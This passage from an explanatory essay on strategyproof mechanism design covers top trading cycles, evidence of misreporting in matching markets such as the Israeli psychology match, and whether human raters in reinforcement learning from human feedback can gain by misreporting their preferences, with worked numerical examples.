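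With two budget lines, every continuous strategyproof rule that treats members alike and lines alike is a moving-phantom rule. Freeman and colleagues asked whether this was also true for three or more lines. De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, found other such rules, but proved that they are subject to the same known limits on fairness as moving-phantom rules.

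### Exchanging jobs

Ann, Bea and Cal now work for the same employer, Ann in the archive, Bea in the kitchen and Cal in the garden. They would like to swap jobs.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | kitchen | garden | archive |
| Bea | garden | archive | kitchen |
| Cal | kitchen | archive | garden |

There is no order of the three jobs that all of them share, and the employer knows nothing about their tastes. *Top trading cycles*, a procedure devised by David Gale, works anyway:

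1. Everyone points at the person who holds the job she likes best among those still available. She may point at herself.
2. At least one group must form a cycle, in which each person points at the next and the last points at the first. Everyone in a cycle takes the job she is pointing at and leaves with it.
3. The people who remain repeat the process.

In the first round, Ann and Cal point at Bea, and Bea points at Cal. Bea and Cal form a cycle, so Bea gets the garden and Cal gets the kitchen. Only Ann remains, and she keeps the archive, her last choice.

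Nobody can improve on this by lying, as each person's menu shows.

| | Jobs on the menu | Job after an honest report |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | archive | archive |
| Bea | archive, kitchen, garden | garden |
| Cal | archive, kitchen, garden | kitchen |

Bea and Cal get their favourites. Ann would like either of their jobs, but Bea and Cal point at each other whatever she reports. In general, an agent can't break up earlier trades by changing her report, because those trades involve only people who leave before her. An honest report gets her the best of the jobs that remain. She also gains nothing by leaving earlier, because anyone who points at her, directly or through a chain of other people, stays in the procedure until she leaves.

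This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because each agent cares only about her own job. There are six ways to assign three jobs to three people, and 720 strict rankings of these six assignments. But Ann is indifferent between the two assignments that give her the kitchen, so her preference depends only on how she ranks the three jobs, which she can do in six ways. This shrinks the domain enough to allow a good rule, even though agents can rank the jobs however they like. A trade is easier when one person wants a busy job and another wants a quiet one, whereas in the location problem such a difference would make them disagree about a facility they both have to live with.

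The rule can fail to be strategyproof if people care about each other's jobs. Suppose Cal worries that Ann will lose documents, and he would give up the kitchen to get her out of the archive. If he reports the archive as his favourite job, Ann, Bea and Cal form a single cycle, and Cal gets the archive, Ann the kitchen and Bea the garden. Cal prefers this result, so he gains by misreporting which job he likes best.

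### Do people tell the truth?

People may not realise when honesty is their best strategy. Much of the evidence comes from *deferred acceptance*, a procedure that is strategyproof for applicants in markets where universities or employers also rank them. Each applicant first applies to her top choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choices. This continues until every applicant either has a place or has nowhere left to apply. Programmes can replace an applicant they have kept with a better one who applies later, so applying first to an unlikely programme doesn't hurt an applicant's chances elsewhere.

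Before 2014, most psychology graduate programmes in Israel ran their own admissions. In *Redesigning the Israeli Psychology Master's Match* (2017), Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer describe how they replaced this system with a central match. In *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* (2020), they used data from the match to study whether applicants were honest.

Researchers usually can't see people's true preferences, so they can't tell which rankings are false. In the Israeli match, they could identify some false rankings because applicants could rank the same programme with and without funding as two separate options. The funding came with no conditions, so nobody had a good reason to prefer the unfunded place. Yet applicants often ranked it higher, or asked only for the unfunded place. This method detects only one kind of misreporting. *incentive compatibility is not enough*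 (2020), a post on a market-design blog, suggests that the applicants may have been confused, and notes that researchers have since observed misreporting in other markets.

An experiment can measure misreporting more directly, because the researchers decide what each outcome is worth to the participants. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, recruited 1,714 medical students who had just gone through the match that assigns new doctors to hospitals. The students completed a similar matching task online for money, and 23 per cent misreported their preferences. They were well educated and had recently used a strategyproof procedure with their careers at stake.

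Many false reports are harmless, since an applicant loses nothing by leaving out a programme that would have rejected her. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) compares studies of obvious misreports in Israel, Hungary and Australia. In Israel and Australia, at most a fifth of them kept the applicant from a better place. In Hungary the estimate was 12 to 19 per cent, and the harmful ones lost applicants about $3,000 to $3,500 on average. Families who are less skilled at gaming the system remain at a disadvantage if they don't understand that they should be honest, even though, as Rees-Jones and Skowronek point out, supporters of strategyproof school admissions argue that such rules protect these families.

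Confusion is the most common explanation. Li (2017) observed that deferred acceptance is not *obviously* strategyproof. An applicant can see that honesty is safe only by thinking through what would happen under many different sets of reports. When Li replaced this kind of procedure with one where people take turns choosing from what is left, most of the mistakes disappeared. This supports describing a rule to participants as a menu, as Gonczarowski and colleagues propose.

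*Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* offers another explanation. A student who ranks a prestigious school first may start to hope for it and then feel a rejection as a loss, so she may leave it out to avoid the disappointment. In the experimental evidence the paper discusses, the same people reported honestly or dishonestly depending on the score the experimenter gave them, which is hard to explain if they didn't understand the rules. If this explanation is right, a clearer description won't be enough to make everyone honest, because the procedure is strategyproof for students who care only about which school they get, and these students also care about avoiding disappointment.

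### Training a shared AI model

AI companies often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters compare pairs of answers, a program uses their choices to estimate how much they value different kinds of answer, and the company trains the model to give answers with a high estimated value. Raters who disagree about how the model should behave have a reason to misreport their preferences, because they all share the same model.

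*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem without payments. Each answer has $d$ measurable features, such as how detailed or cautious it is. Each of the $k$ raters has a private weight for every feature, and an answer's value to her is the weighted sum of its features. She labels $n$ pairs of answers that the company chose in advance. An honest rater usually picks the answer she values more, and is more reliable when the difference in value is large. A dishonest rater labels the pairs as if she had different weights. The company wants to maximise the average value to the raters.

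Estimating everyone's weights and choosing the answer with the highest total value is not strategyproof. In the paper's example, one agent cares only about detail and another only about caution.

| Answer | Detail | Caution | Value to Ann | Value to Bea | Total | Total if Ann lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

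If both are honest, the model gives the first answer. If Ann labels the pairs as if she disliked caution as much as she likes detail, the model gives the second, which she prefers. She gains by exaggerating, as a resident does when a town averages the reported locations. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single dishonest rater can make such a method's result almost worthless to the group.

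They also prove that under any strategyproof method, the average value can fall short of the best possible by at least $(k-1)/k$, where a rater's favourite answer is worth 1 to her. The method then achieves at most $1/k$ of the best average, however many comparisons the raters make.

The proof gives every answer a feature of its own, so the raters' weights can produce any ranking of the answers. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method without a lottery must then have a dictator or choose between at most two answers. Suppose there are ten raters, and the dictator's favourite answer is worth almost nothing to the other nine. The other nine share a favourite, which the dictator values almost as much as her own. The method chooses an answer with a total value of about 1, although another has a total of almost 10. If the method can choose between only two answers, both may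 be worth almost nothing to everyone. Lotteries don't improve the bound, because the raters may all have different favourites but share a second choice that is almost as good, which a lottery over dictators never selects.

A shared model lacks the conditions that help with budgets and jobs. The answers have no common order, the company doesn't know which raters want more or less of a feature, and everyone shares the consequences.

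### A median of the raters' weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility by assuming that the company can adjust each feature independently. If detail and caution can each range from −1 to 1, for example, the model can reach every combination of the two. These combinations form a rectangle, or a box if there are more features.

The method estimates each rater's weights from her labels, with a margin of error. For each feature, it takes the median of the raters' weights. It then chooses the model with the highest worst-case value across the medians that the margins of error allow.

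If the company knew the reported weights exactly, this would be a majority vote on each feature. Caution, for example, would go to its upper limit if its median weight were positive and to its lower limit if it were negative. Only the sign of a rater's weight would matter, so exaggerating the weight would have no effect, and reporting the wrong sign would only add a vote for the limit the rater likes less. The planner used the same kind of rule to put a prison in one corner of a rectangle.

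In practice the company has to estimate the weights, and an error can change the sign of a median, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. A rater can gain at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$ by lying, provided her comparisons cover the relevant kinds of answer well enough. With 100 times as many comparisons, this limit is ten times lower.

Like other majority votes, the method ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose Ann's weight for caution is 5, while Bea's and Cal's are −1. The median is −1, so the method makes the model as incautious as possible, which gives the three people a total value of −3. Making the model as cautious as possible would give them a total of 3.

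Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the loss disappears as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, if there are enough comparisons per rater. Their bound on it is of the order of

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}.$$

The first term relies on the median weight getting closer to the average as the company adds raters. This happens if opinions are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. If a third of a large population agrees with Ann and the rest agree with Bea and Cal, the median stays at −1 and the average at 1, no matter how many raters the company recruits.

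The assumption about independent features also matters. More detailed answers may have to be longer, for example, so the company can't always set detail and length separately. Suppose the model can give only the two answers in the earlier table, and three raters have these weights:

| | Weight for detail | Weight for caution | Value of first answer | Value of second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
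| Ann | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Bea | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cal | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.375 |

The median weights are 0.5 for detail and 0.4 for caution, so the first answer is worth 0.45 and the second 0.375. The model gives the first answer, although Ann and Cal prefer the second. If Ann claims not to care about caution, the median weight for caution falls to 0.2. The first answer is then worth only 0.35, so the model gives the second and Ann gains.

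### Voting on one question at a time

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) also assume that a rater values answers by a weighted sum of their features, but they don't need the features to be independent. In their model, each question the AI system faces has two possible answers, and a rater's overall utility is her average utility across all the questions. The company estimates which answer each rater prefers and decides each question by a vote. A rater can't gain by misreporting, because supporting an answer never makes it less likely to win and a vote on one question doesn't affect the others.

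The company can also let a randomly drawn rater decide each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary training on pooled labels has the same average effect, as long as the training questions resemble those the model will face and raters always pick the answer they prefer. Under these conditions, ordinary training is strategyproof. If honest raters sometimes pick the answer they like less, as Kleine Buening and colleagues assume, a rater could gain by always picking her favourite. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues criticise also use estimates of how strongly each rater feels, which gives raters another reason to exaggerate.

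Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random choice can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total utility when a few people care strongly about something and most others mildly prefer the opposite. They also tested it on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models, which 2,387 people rated. It lost only a limited part of the best total in these data, because such extreme disagreements didn't arise. Some language-model raters were still worse off than if the model had picked its answers at random.
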